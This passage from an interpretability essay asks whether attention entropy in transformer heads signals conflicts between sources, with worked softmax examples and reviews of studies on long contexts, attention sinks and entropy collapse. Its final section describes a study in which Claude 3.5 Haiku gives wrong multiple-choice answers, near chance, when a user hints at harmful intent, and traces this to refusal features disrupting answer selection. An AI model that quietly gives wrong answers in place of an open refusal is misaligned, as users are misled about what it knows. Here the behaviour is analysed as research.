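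When one target scores 4 and the other nine tokens score 0, the exponentials add up to $Z = e^4 + 9 = 63.6$. The target gets $54.6/63.6 = 0.858$ of the weight and each of the other tokens gets 0.016. Entropy equals $\log Z$ minus the weighted average of the scores, because $\log a_j = s_j - \log Z$, so here it is $4.15 - 3.43 = 0.72$.

The tie raises entropy to 1.04 nats, as expected if diffuse attention signals conflict. But if one rival scores 8 and the other 4, entropy falls to 0.11, well below the 0.72 of a lone target at 4. A conflict that one side wins decisively can therefore have lower entropy than a case with no rival. Part of the drop comes from the winner's higher score, since a lone target at 8 has an entropy of only 0.03. Compared with that baseline, the rival raises entropy, but by less than 0.1 nats.

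A short derivation shows when a push raises entropy and when it lowers it. Write $\bar{s} = \sum_i a_i s_i$ for the weighted average score, so that $H = \log Z - \bar{s}$. Using the responses of the weights given earlier, the derivative with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_j} = a_j - a_j - \sum_i s_i \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -a_j\,(s_j - \bar{s})$$

Raising a score increases entropy if the score is below the attention-weighted average score and decreases it if the score is above. Suppose the first target's score stays at 4 while a rival's climbs from 0. Entropy rises from 0.72 to a peak of 1.07 when the rival reaches about 3.49, and is already falling when the two scores tie at 4. Once the rival passes about 5.25, entropy is lower than at the start, although the first target still has more than a fifth of the weight.

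The same rule covers suppression. Suppressing a single leading target makes attention more diffuse. If the suppression exactly cancels the promotion, the weights become uniform. Suppressing one of two tied targets briefly raises entropy to 1.07, then lowers it to 0.72 as that target's score reaches 0. When promotion outweighs suppression, the weights show no trace of the opposition. For example, promoting a target by 8 and suppressing it by 4 gives the same weights as promoting it by 4 alone.

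### From diffuse attention to conflict

The inference from a high-entropy query to a routing conflict needs several premises:

1. Several positions match the query strongly.
2. They match because of different demands on the query.
3. Those demands are incompatible.
4. The split in this head affects what the model does next.

High entropy shows only that a few positions do not hold nearly all the weight, not that several positions match strongly. Nguyen and colleagues take it as a sign of almost the opposite, that a head has no dominant pattern, so their method estimates such heads coarsely. In the ten-token example, a lone target with a score of 3.42 has an entropy of 1.04, the same as two targets tied at 4. The full set of weights distinguishes the two cases, with 0.77 on the lone target and 0.47 on each of the tied targets.

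Even when several positions match, they may all be relevant to the same request. Lee and colleagues also studied heads that pick out items of a given category, such as fruits or animals, from a list. Each prompt contained at least five items from each category. A head that spread its attention evenly over five fruits would have an entropy of $\log 5$, or 1.61, though all five fit the same request. Attanasio and colleagues based their training method on the interpretation that diffuse attention draws on a wider context, which also involves no conflict between sources.

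The premise about incompatibility is the hardest to check from attention patterns, and the example below of adding two numbers shows why. The last premise is also uncertain, because a blend in one head does not leave the choice of source unresolved in the whole model. Another head may read one of the two sources cleanly, and a later layer may cancel what the first head added.

Even if conflict tends to raise entropy, most diffuse queries could have other causes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of queries involve a conflict and 60% of those are diffuse, while 30% of all other queries are diffuse. Conflict then doubles the chance of diffuse attention, but fewer than one in ten diffuse queries involve a conflict (3% of all queries out of 31.5%). To detect conflict from entropy, a researcher would need estimates of all three rates for the head being studied, and these may well change with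 the kind of text.

### Two operands and two contradictory passages

A head that attends from the last token of "36+62=" might give each number a score of 4 and the other tokens 0, because the sum depends on both numbers. Another head might attend from the end of a question about the date of a meeting, where one passage gives Monday and another gives Tuesday. It might also give each day a score of 4 and the other tokens 0. With ten visible tokens, each head puts a weight of 0.47 on each of its two high-scoring tokens and has an entropy of 1.04.

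In the first case, the task requires the head to split its attention between both numbers. In the second, the head blends two answers when the model can give only one. The attention weights are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can tell the cases apart, including Shannon entropy and Rényi entropy of any order.

Masking one number or one day lowers entropy from 1.04 to 0.65 in both cases, so entropy alone still doesn't distinguish them. The output would differ. Masking the Tuesday passage should make the model more confident of Monday, but masking one of the operands should remove its basis for any answer. The causal condition in the definition captures this difference, because Monday and Tuesday push the answer in opposing directions, while 36 and 62 jointly determine it.

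The model does need both operands, although a single head that fetches both is an idealisation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained substitute for the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, made of many thousands of narrow heads, each writing along one direction. On "36+62=", three of these heads brought information about the first number to the last position. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads did the same for 62. The result shows that the layers move information about both numbers to the same position, with no contradiction to resolve. It does not show that any head in the original model divides its weight between the two numbers, because separate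 substitute heads fetched them.

### Disagreement between heads

Per-head entropy is calculated from one head's weights, so it cannot show whether that head disagrees with another. If one head gives Monday a score of 4 and another gives Tuesday a score of 4, each has an entropy of 0.72, the same as if both favoured Monday. The divergence between heads, described above, reflects this disagreement, but it would be just as large if one head attended to 36 and the other to 62.

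Knowing which heads a function uses would help, but functions and heads do not correspond one to one. Under the hypothesis of attention superposition, one head takes part in several functions and one function is spread over several heads, just as a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model with two heads, trained to reproduce the combined effect of five generated attention patterns by mixing them. Each pattern had its own rule for what to copy. The five functions shared the two heads in a regular geometric arrangement, though mostly when each function copied only a little information.

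When several functions share an attention head, the head's attention can be diffuse even if each function reads from only one token. For example, an even mixture of five functions that each read a different token has an entropy of 1.61 nats.

Evidence from trained language models points the same way. He and colleagues also built their substitute for Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads in each layer, and calculated how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each narrow head. About half of the narrow heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (This breakdown, from their appendix, conflicts with their main text, which says that only about 25% are spread over several heads.) The narrow heads share their queries and keys in groups of 64, so they are better evidence about what the layer copies than about why it attends where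 it does. In an 18-layer model, Jermyn and colleagues needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy when they tied each function to a single head. They also found signs that functions extend across layers.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give the most concrete case, from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split the weight matrices into simple parts, so that each attention score is a sum over pairs of one query part and one key part. One head in the second layer looks like a textbook "previous token head", but on average it gives the previous token only about 60% of its attention. One query part contributes to two behaviours in this head. It draws attention to the last few tokens when paired with one key part, and to boundaries further back when paired with another, which is active on punctuation,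 brackets, line breaks and words such as "the". Both behaviours also occur in other heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The researchers suggest that competition between such pairs may be why some heads attend only to nearby boundaries.

Several functions compete for that head's weight, but this is not a conflict under the definition because the previous word and the last comma are not incompatible sources. The 60% is also an average over queries, so it does not show whether the head splits its weight for any single query.

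Superposition can also hide a real conflict by spreading it across several heads. In the ten-token example, suppose that a rival scores 1.5 in each of ten heads whose main target scores 4. The rival gains 0.05 of the attention weight in each head, or 0.51 in total, which is more than the 0.45 it gains from a tie in a single head. If the ten heads copy the same content, the effect on the output is at least as large as the tie's. Yet each head's entropy rises by only 0.13 nats, compared with 0.32 for the tie, and ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide such a small rise.

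Opposing terms in a head's scores can also be mistaken for competing aims in the model. Lee and colleagues trained a single small head to find an item by two independent sets of properties. When the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, it packed them into shared dimensions, and unrelated properties began to interact in the scores. Some positive and negative terms in a large model may be a similar side effect of limited space. If an intervention shows that such a term changes which source the head reads, the term still matters to the outcome, but it is weak evidence that the model has two competing aims.

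### Which conflicts entropy can register

Per-head entropy can rise when two sources compete within one head and neither receives much more attention than the other. The rise is measured against the same head's entropy at the same position when one of the sources is absent, because the absolute value also depends on how strong the matches are and how many tokens are visible. Entropy can also rise when a source that would otherwise receive the most attention is suppressed, though full suppression leaves the same uniform weights as a failure to find anything relevant.

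Attention entropy cannot detect a disagreement between heads that each attend to a single source, and it rises little or not at all when one of the conflicting sources clearly dominates. These cases may matter most in practice, because a model that has to give one answer will often be relying mainly on one source by the time it answers. Even when entropy does rise, it cannot distinguish contradictory sources from complementary ones. Telling them apart requires examining the contents of the sources and intervening on each one.

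## Causes of diffuse attention other than conflict

A head can have high attention entropy even when no sources compete for its weight. The text may be long, the head may be untrained, its function may be to average over tokens, or the input may have a format that was absent from the training data. Low entropy also has causes other than a lack of conflict, so it doesn't rule out a conflict.

### Longer texts

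If a head's scores stay within a fixed range, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as more tokens become visible. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose all $n$ scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$ for the spread. One token's exponential is at most $e^M$, and the $n$ exponentials add up to at least $n e^m$, so

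$$a_k \le \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Swapping the two limits gives $a_k \ge e^{-\delta}/n$, so each weight stays within a constant factor of $1/n$.

A transformer's scores stay within a fixed range. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward blocks are continuous and map a bounded region to another bounded region, while a head's output is an average of values and stays within the region they span. Queries, keys and scores therefore have limits that do not depend on the length of the text. The result applies to heads that attend to the whole text; for a head with a window of 128 tokens, the effect stops growing once the window is full.

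Normalising entropy does not remove the effect. Since no weight exceeds $e^\delta/n$, every $-\log a_j$ is at least $\log n - \delta$, and so is their weighted average, which is the entropy. Dividing by $\log n$ gives

$$\frac{H}{\log n} \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{\log n}$$

and the right-hand side approaches 1 as the text grows. The made-up head from the previous section, with a target at score 4 and all other scores at 0, shows how quickly this can happen.

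| Visible tokens | Weight of a lone target | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Entropy with a second target at 4 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 3.61 | 0.78 | 3.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 6.75 | 0.98 | 6.62 |

Among 1,000 tokens, the target still gets 55 times the weight of any other token, but the others together get 95% of the total. The target would need a score of about 8.7 to get 86% again.

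The last column shows that two strong matches in a long prompt can make attention less diffuse than one, which makes conflict harder to detect from entropy. A tied rival raises entropy with ten tokens but lowers it with 25 or more. Raising a score lowers entropy when that score is above the attention-weighted average. Among 1,000 tokens the average is only 0.2, so a rival climbing from 0 to 4 is above it for nearly the whole climb.

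How soon real heads disperse depends on their spread. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's small open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B. A token can hold more than half the weight only if fewer than $e^\delta$ other tokens are visible, where $\delta$ is the spread. This limit is about 300 tokens for Gemma 2B's average spread and 2.6 million for its largest, so it matters for a typical head in an ordinary document but hardly at all for the sharpest heads.

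Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. The head concentrated its weight on the largest item at the set sizes it was trained on, but spread it more evenly as they repeatedly doubled the set beyond those sizes. When they prompted Gemma 2B for the maximum of a list, the entropy of its first-layer heads rose with the list's length. The small model is the clearer evidence, because raw entropy would rise somewhat on longer lists even if the heads kept a fixed share of their weight on the maximum.

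An experiment on conflict should therefore hold length constant. If it compares a prompt with two contradictory passages to a prompt with one, it should replace the missing passage with neutral text of the same length. A second check is to cube each stored attention weight and rescale, which is the same as tripling every score. Among 1,000 tokens, this reduces the effective number of tokens from 856 to 1.08 for the lone target and from 746 to 2.08 for the tied pair.

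### Untrained heads and heads that average

Before training, the query and key matrices hold small random numbers, so the scores barely differ and attention is nearly even. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) assume exactly even weights when analysing untrained transformers, and report a proof that this holds in the limit of very many key dimensions. Simulations with about 512 dimensions matched their theory closely.

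An approximation by Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, shows how little small differences matter. If the $N$ scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with a small variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$H \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{2N}\,\sigma^2$$

so a variance of 0.1 costs about 0.05 nats. Even a variance of 1 left 4.9 nats in their simulation with 200 tokens, where the maximum is 5.3.

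Attention can remain diffuse even after training. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 573 million parameters from scratch and tracked the normalised entropy of every head at the last token. The entropy of every head in the first layer stayed close to 1 throughout training. Those heads may never have specialised, or their role in the model may require evenly spread attention.

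Some computations require a head to spread its attention evenly. Veličković and colleagues contrast the maximum of a list, which equals one of its items, with the average, which depends on all of them. A head that estimated a text's language from all its words, for example, would have high entropy on every text, even though no word would be incompatible with the rest.

Chen and colleagues argue that high-entropy heads are important. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 448 heads, they found four heads whose normalised entropy at the last token stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks, which ranged from school arithmetic to questions about long documents. In sample prompts, half of such a head's weight went to tokens that were scattered over the text and relevant to the reasoning. Three other heads stayed below 0.06 on all tasks and mostly attended to nearby tokens or a sink.

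Disabling the four high-entropy heads cut the model's score on competition mathematics from 27 to 5. The score was 25 with the three low-entropy heads disabled, and 20 to 25 with each of four randomly chosen sets of heads disabled. On school arithmetic, disabling the high-entropy heads cut the score from 32 to 7, compared with 29 for the low-entropy heads and 27 to 37 for the random sets. The loss was much smaller when the model had to find a fact planted in a long text. Disabling the high-entropy heads cut that score from 81 to 69, while the most harmful random set cut it to 72.

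The experiment probably overstates the role of entropy. Three of the four high-entropy heads are in the first layer and one is in the second, so disabling them disturbs the input to almost every later layer. The random sets lie mostly deeper, and none includes more than one first-layer head. One random set includes the high-entropy head from the second layer, although the researchers say they excluded such heads. Disabling that set did not change the arithmetic score. Disabling the four high-entropy heads lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, to 18, below the 25 expected from guessing. That looks more like general damage to the model than the loss of a skill for combining evidence. A fair control would disable other heads in the same two layers.

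Some evidence also points the other way. Chen and colleagues cite a pruning method, HIES, whose developers removed high-entropy heads without much loss, though they tested it only on sentiment classification. Chen and colleagues' own training method, which repeatedly runs the two highest-entropy heads in selected layers, raised average benchmark scores by 0.3 to 1.0 points at its best setting for each model size. These results come from single runs, so some of the gain may be chance.

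Whatever the four heads do, their high entropy is unlikely to be a sign of conflict. It persisted across 11 unrelated tasks, while a conflict between sources should depend on the prompt.

### Unfamiliar input formats

Attention can also become diffuse because the model receives familiar content in an unfamiliar arrangement. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies parallel context encoding, which saves computation by splitting a long context into pieces. Tokens in one piece cannot attend to tokens in another, and position numbers restart in each piece. Only the query at the end, such as a question about the documents, can attend to everything. The researchers applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B without further training, so the model had previously processed only unbroken text.

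Performance fell as the number of pieces grew, and the attention entropy of the query tokens rose well above its normal level. This entropy was averaged over all heads and layers. On plain text prediction, its correlation with the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was about 0.95 across settings. Both quantities rise with the number of pieces, so a high correlation was likely even if neither affects the other.

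Zhang and colleagues traced the rise in entropy to smaller attention scores. When the model encoded the pieces separately, the key vectors were shorter, especially for the first token of each piece. Shorter keys tend to give smaller scores, which flatten the softmax. Extra attention sinks may also contribute, since the first token of each piece can act as a sink. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 64 sinks has an entropy of 4.16 nats, even though the sinks do not contradict one another.

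The researchers tried two ways of lowering entropy. The first puts the same short prefix in front of every piece, so that the pieces share an attention sink instead of each having its own. The prefix's wording hardly matters, and even line breaks work. The second, selective attention, adds up the five largest weights in each piece, keeps the pieces with the highest totals, sets the weights on the rest to 0 and rescales the others. With contexts of 8,000 tokens split into 64 pieces, keeping two pieces had the following effect.

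| Task | Ordinary encoding | 64 pieces | 64 pieces, two kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text after seeing examples | 66.0 | 10.8 | 33.0 |
| Answering questions from retrieved documents | 60.3 | 33.0 | 48.5 |
| Recalling planted facts | 99.5 | 0.0 | 24.9 |

Selection recovered between a quarter and just over half of the loss. The shared prefix helped more with classification, where the answer may depend on examples in many pieces. The prefix lowered entropy, but with many pieces entropy stayed above the level of ordinary encoding. Selection sometimes lowered it below that level.

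These gains do not show that high entropy caused the failures, because both remedies also change other things. The prefix alters the keys and values of every later token, and selection removes irrelevant text. Keeping one piece instead of two should lower entropy further, yet it gave worse scores on all three tasks. Another test used the keys from ordinary encoding but kept the values from the separate pieces. Except in text prediction, this did not always beat the two remedies combined, so part of the damage lies in the values, which hold the content that heads copy.

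A study of conflicting documents can run into the same problem if its prompts have an unusual structure. Presenting the same documents in the same structure, but without the contradiction, would show how much of the entropy comes from the format.

### Sinks and idle heads

When nothing in a text matches a head's query, the head may put nearly all its attention weight on a sink. The three low-entropy heads in Qwen3-0.6B fit this description, since disabling them changed little.

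A head can be idle on one text and active on another. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) sorts the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by how their entropy changes over a long text. In "rigid" heads, entropy never exceeds 0.00001 nats, which requires one position to take all but about a millionth of the weight. In "dynamic" heads, it fluctuates. The same head could be rigid in one context and dynamic in another. The paper measures entropy between segments of text, each represented by the largest and smallest entries of its queries and keys, and its pseudocode omits the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Both choices tend to exaggerate the scores, so the entropy of single queries in these heads is probably higher. Rigidity also doesn't prove that a head is idle, because a head that always attends to the previous token would also have an entropy near 0.

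An idle head that becomes active can look like a head in conflict. Suppose a head gives 0.99 of its weight to a sink and 0.01 to one other token, then matches that token and splits its weight evenly between the two. Entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69 nats, although the head reads from a single source. Dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weight gives an entropy of 0 both before and after, which shows that the rise did not come from conflict.

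Training itself may favour low entropy even when the task does not require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a stripped-down head with one trainable score and one trainable value per position. Only the weighted sum of the values affects the loss, so the head could succeed with even weights or with all its weight on one position. Let $u_i$ measure how far the value at position $i$ points in the direction that the task rewards. For a two-way classification task, training by very small steps changes scores and values at the rates

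$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \gamma\, a_i \Big(u_i - \sum_j a_j u_j\Big), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma\, c\, a_i$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\gamma$ is positive and shrinks as the loss falls. A position with a better value than the weighted average gains score relative to the others, and a position with more weight has its value improved faster. The two effects feed each other. Starting from equal scores and slightly different values, the position that is ahead at the start ends up with all the weight.

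Varre and colleagues offer this as an explanation of attention sinks. In a small transformer, a sink formed with softmax attention but not with two alternatives whose weights need not sum to 1. Their proof covers a single fixed target and leaves out queries, keys and the sharing of values between positions, so it establishes a tendency but cannot predict which heads of a language model will concentrate their attention. It still gives a reason why a head might have low entropy without having resolved a conflict between sources.

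### Entropy collapse

Researchers first worried about low attention entropy because it accompanied failed training runs. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) used the name "entropy collapse" for attention entropy falling close to 0 during training while the loss oscillates or diverges. To test for a causal link, they multiplied all attention scores in a vision transformer by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy fell to nearly 0 and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy. The test does not isolate the effect of entropy, because multiplying the scores also makes them more sensitive to every change in the query and key matrices.

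They also proved how low entropy can go. Let $\sigma$ be the product of the largest singular value of $W_K W_Q^\top$, which measures how much the query and key matrices can amplify their input, and that of $XX^\top$, where $X$ holds the input vectors. With $T$ tokens and $\beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$,

$$H \ge \log\big(1 + (T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1 + (T-1)\beta}$$

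The right-hand side of the formula is the entropy of a head with one target that scores $\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}$ above all the other tokens, which is the most concentrated pattern that scores of limited total size can produce. With ten tokens and $\sigma = 3.79$, the gap is 4 and the bound is 0.72 nats, the same as the entropy of the lone target in the table above. For large $\sigma$, the bound falls roughly like $T\sigma e^{-\sigma}$, so very low entropy can become possible quite suddenly as the matrices grow. Larger matrices do not guarantee low entropy, because large scores that are all alike still give even weights.

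Zhai and colleagues therefore controlled the growth of the matrices by dividing each by its largest singular value and multiplying it by a single learned number. Seven of eight training configurations of their vision transformer diverged without this change. All eight converged with the change and with some normalisation layers removed.

Hong and Lee later focused on the variance of the scores. In their simulation with 200 tokens, entropy fell from 4.9 nats to 3.7, 2.3 and 0.012 as the standard deviation of the scores rose from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. When they trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters, entropy declined gradually while the gradients grew and the loss became unstable. Normalising queries and keys before the dot product limits the variance, and it kept both entropy and training stable. They explain the link between entropy and gradients by the Frobenius norm of the attention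 matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which appears in an upper bound on the gradients. This norm is 1 when attention is even for all $N$ queries and $\sqrt{N}$ when each query attends to one token.

Hong and Lee compared the two remedies in a small model made only of attention layers, measuring how much the final loss worsened across a wide range of learning rates. Ordinary softmax attention scored 2.30, the method of Zhai and colleagues 2.18, and normalised queries and keys 1.14. This favours controlling the variance, at least in a model that small.

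Hong and Lee at first treat entropy collapse and attention sinks as the same thing, but later distinguish them. Collapse means that each query attends to one token, and a sink means that many queries attend to the same token.

Larger scores can also hide a conflict. With ten visible tokens and two rivals at 4 and 3, entropy is 1.05 nats. Tripling all the scores keeps the sources in the same order but lowers entropy to 0.19. If two models, or two checkpoints of one model, differ in the scale of their scores, the one with lower entropy may therefore have the same conflict. The check that raises weights to the third power has the same problem, because it keeps a close tie visible but suppresses a somewhat weaker rival.

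### Telling the causes apart

Most of these causes should produce the same entropy after an experimenter removes the contradiction and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Complementary sources, such as the two numbers in "36+62=", are the exception.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Comparison that would separate it from conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | All weights shrink as tokens are added, while the ratios between them stay the same | Replace one source with neutral text of equal length; raise the weights to the third power and rescale |
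| Little or no training | Nearly even weights on every text | Compare prompts with and without the second source; compare with an untrained copy of the model |
| Averaging | High entropy on many unrelated tasks | Compare prompts with and without the contradiction; disable the head on prompts without one |
| Complementary sources | A few tokens share most of the weight | Mask each source in turn: the model loses the answer instead of becoming surer of the other one |
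| Unfamiliar format | Smaller scores and higher entropy on average across heads and layers | Present the same content in a familiar format, and consistent content in the unfamiliar one |
| Idle head becoming active | Weight moves from a sink to one source | Drop the sink, rescale and recompute entropy |
| Idle head on a sink | Entropy near 0 whether or not the sources agree | Disable the head: the answer stays the same, and any conflict must be sought in other heads |
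| Large scores | Low entropy even when two sources match almost equally well | Compare the scores themselves, or divide them by a constant before the softmax |

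## A traced conflict: refusing against answering

Researchers cannot tell from entropy alone why attention is diffuse, but they have traced one probable routing conflict by other means. Anthropic published this work in November 2025, in the preliminary study of Claude 3.5 Haiku mentioned earlier. The study uses multiple-choice questions with two options. The model gives the right letter when a user asks the question plainly, but often gives the wrong one when the user first hints at using the answer to cause harm. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

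The researchers paired each of 129 questions with a statement of harmful intent. Accuracy was 100% without the statements and 48.1% (62 of 129) with them. Guessing would give about 50%, while a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to 0. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, still scored 100% with the statements. Later training must therefore have brought out the effect, but the researchers do not know whether it created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. They ask readers to treat the results as they would a colleague's presentation of "preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting", not as a mature paper.

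### How the model normally picks a letter

Kamath and colleagues had earlier asked the same model what year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A "correct answer" feature was active on the tokens of "1945". At the last position of the prompt, features that signal the need for a multiple-choice answer interacted with it and raised the attention score. The query's constant bias also raised the score, so these heads tend to favour correct answers even when the prompt doesn't ask for a letter. To test this account, the researchers weakened the feature on the right option's tokens and strengthened it on a wrong option's tokens, and report that the results supported it. The later study calls heads that work this way answer selection heads.

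Other models contain a similar signal. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the running vector, on school science questions in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. At the line break after each option, the probes could often predict whether the model would choose that option. In the middle and late layers, the same probes also identified the right option every time on simple questions about colours, without retraining. The position of the winning option became readable just after the last option, while the letter to output became readable only near the answer.

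Still, a correct-answer feature cannot be the whole mechanism. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* gives the example of asking which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, where the model cannot mark the first option as correct before it has processed the second. It also cannot mark any option as correct when the question comes last, but some Llama 3 models scored above 90% in that format and relied on nearly the same heads as when the question came first. Those heads may use different information in the two formats, so the models could still use the feature when the question comes first.

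### Three explanations for the wrong answers

The harm-pressure study considers three explanations. One is that the harmful statement changes which option the model represents as correct. If so, the correct-answer feature should move to the wrong option. The researchers added up the feature's activation over the tokens of each option. Under harm pressure, it was weaker on the right option than before, but still stronger there than on the wrong option in about 93% of cases. The feature was stronger on the wrong option for only about 9 questions, but the model answered 67 wrongly. So on at least 58 questions, the model chose the wrong option even though the feature was stronger on the right one. Wong and colleagues' probes could not have distinguished the option the model represents as correct from the one it chooses, because their training labels were the model's own choices.

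The answer selection heads attend more to the right option without the harmful statement, but with it they frequently attended more to the wrong one. The choice has therefore often gone wrong by the time these heads copy anything. A later step, such as the last feed-forward block, might still reverse a right choice on some questions, but this cannot be the main explanation for the wrong answers.

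The evidence supports the third explanation, that refusal features interfere with the heads' attention. Under harm pressure, the interaction that promotes the right answer is still present, but a second interaction lowers its score. The second interaction involves a query-side feature that the researchers label "refuse and redirect". In a broad collection of texts, this feature is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

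The researchers expected the refuse-and-redirect feature to act against the correct-answer feature, but found no significant interaction between the two. It acts instead against "harm detection" features, which are active on harmful phrases. To judge the strength of this interaction, they compared it with those of 1,000 random pairs of features in a typical answer selection head. It was 3.4 standard deviations below their mean. If interactions followed a normal distribution, about one random pair in 3,000 would be at least as negative. Such a decomposition has many thousands of features, so plenty of other pairs would also pass that mark. The interaction is therefore strong, but this comparison doesn't establish that it causes the wrong answers.

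Evidence from other models supports treating harm detection and refusal as two features. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal in three open models. Steering along each direction had different effects on the models' judgments of whether a request was harmful.

A simplified formula shows what the explanation requires. Let $s_R$ and $s_W$ be the attention scores of the right and wrong options. Then

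$$s_R - s_W = p - r\,(h_R - h_W)$$

where $p$ is the advantage that the right option gets from the correct-answer feature, $h_R$ and $h_W$ are the strengths of harm detection on the two options, and $r$ combines the strength of the refusal feature with the size of its interaction with harm detection. If both options look equally harmful, the bracket is 0 and the refusal feature lowers both scores by the same amount, so the right option stays ahead. The wrong option can overtake it only if harm detection is stronger on the right option. That is plausible, because the right answer is the one that would help the user do harm.

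### Interventions and an unexplained asymmetry

The researchers tested the mechanism by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction in the model's activations. When they weakened the refuse-and-redirect feature, accuracy under harm pressure rose from 48.1% to 93%. They got the same result when they weakened it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. Attention in the answer selection heads also moved back towards the right option.

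The narrower test is more informative because it changes where those heads read without changing the contents available to them. If the refusal feature had made the wrong letter more likely in some other way, steering the queries alone would not have undone the effect. The weaker correct-answer feature also cannot account for most of the errors, since accuracy recovered without any direct change to that feature.

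If the steering pushes the refusal feature below zero instead of just switching it off, $r$ becomes negative and the option that looks more harmful gains score. That would favour the right answer more than removing the conflict alone would, so 93% could overstate the feature's part. The correct-answer feature also marked the right option on 93% of questions, but the two figures measure different things, and it is unclear whether the same nine or so questions account for both shortfalls.

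A label such as "refuse and redirect" is weaker evidence than a steering result. In a May 2026 note with the same lead author, Anthropic describes two features that both appear to stand for the colour green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other, which turned out to concern the numerical codes for green used in web design, changed nothing.

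In another intervention, the researchers strengthened harm detection on the wrong option, and accuracy rose to 81%. This fits the formula, in which raising $h_W$ has the same effect on the gap between the scores as lowering $h_R$. But accuracy did not consistently recover when they lowered $h_R$ by weakening harm detection on the right option.

The researchers offer several possible reasons for the asymmetry. The model may assess harm over many layers, whereas steering in a single layer can disable the refusal feature. Strengthening harm detection did require steering in more layers, including earlier ones. Several harm features may also be active on the right option, so weakening one leaves the others in place, whereas a large enough increase in one can outweigh the rest. Part of the model's activity also lies outside the features, and it too interacts with refuse-and-redirect, in ways the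 researchers have not worked out. The formula is therefore incomplete, and the harm side of the mechanism is less certain than the refusal side.

Even so, the case nearly meets the working definition of a routing conflict. The two options are incompatible sources, because the model has to give one letter. Removing the refusal feature's contribution moves attention towards the right option. Removing the correct-answer feature's contribution should move attention away from that option, but the evidence comes from the earlier tests on ordinary questions, not from questions under harm pressure.

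The same mechanism may extend beyond multiple choice. The researchers searched for other features that interact negatively with refuse-and-redirect and found one for users listing medical symptoms, when the model typically declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor. They found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. They present both as starting points and do not report steering tests for them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports causal evidence in Llama-3.1-8B that selecting an answer competes with refusing, though the model usually answered the questions in that study.

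### What entropy would have shown

The harm-pressure study describes muddled scores that give the two options similar attention, often with slightly more going to the wrong one. It does not report attention entropy, so a hypothetical head is used here to show how entropy might respond.

Suppose the head can attend to ten tokens, one for each of the two options and eight others with a score of 0. Each option starts with a score of 3, and the correct-answer feature adds 2 to the correct one. Under harm pressure, the refusal feature subtracts 2.2 from the correct option's score and leaves the wrong option's score unchanged. The last column gives the entropy after dropping the eight other tokens and rescaling.

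| Illustrative case | Scores (right, wrong) | Weights (right, wrong) | Entropy (nats) | Entropy over the two options (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 5, 3 | 0.84, 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Harm pressure | 2.8, 3 | 0.37, 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.69 |
| Harm pressure, refusal feature removed | 5, 3 | 0.84, 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Harm pressure, wrong option made to look harmful | 2.8, 0.8 | 0.62, 0.08 | 1.49 | 0.37 |
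| No harmful statement, model cannot tell which option is right | 3, 3 | 0.42, 0.42 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
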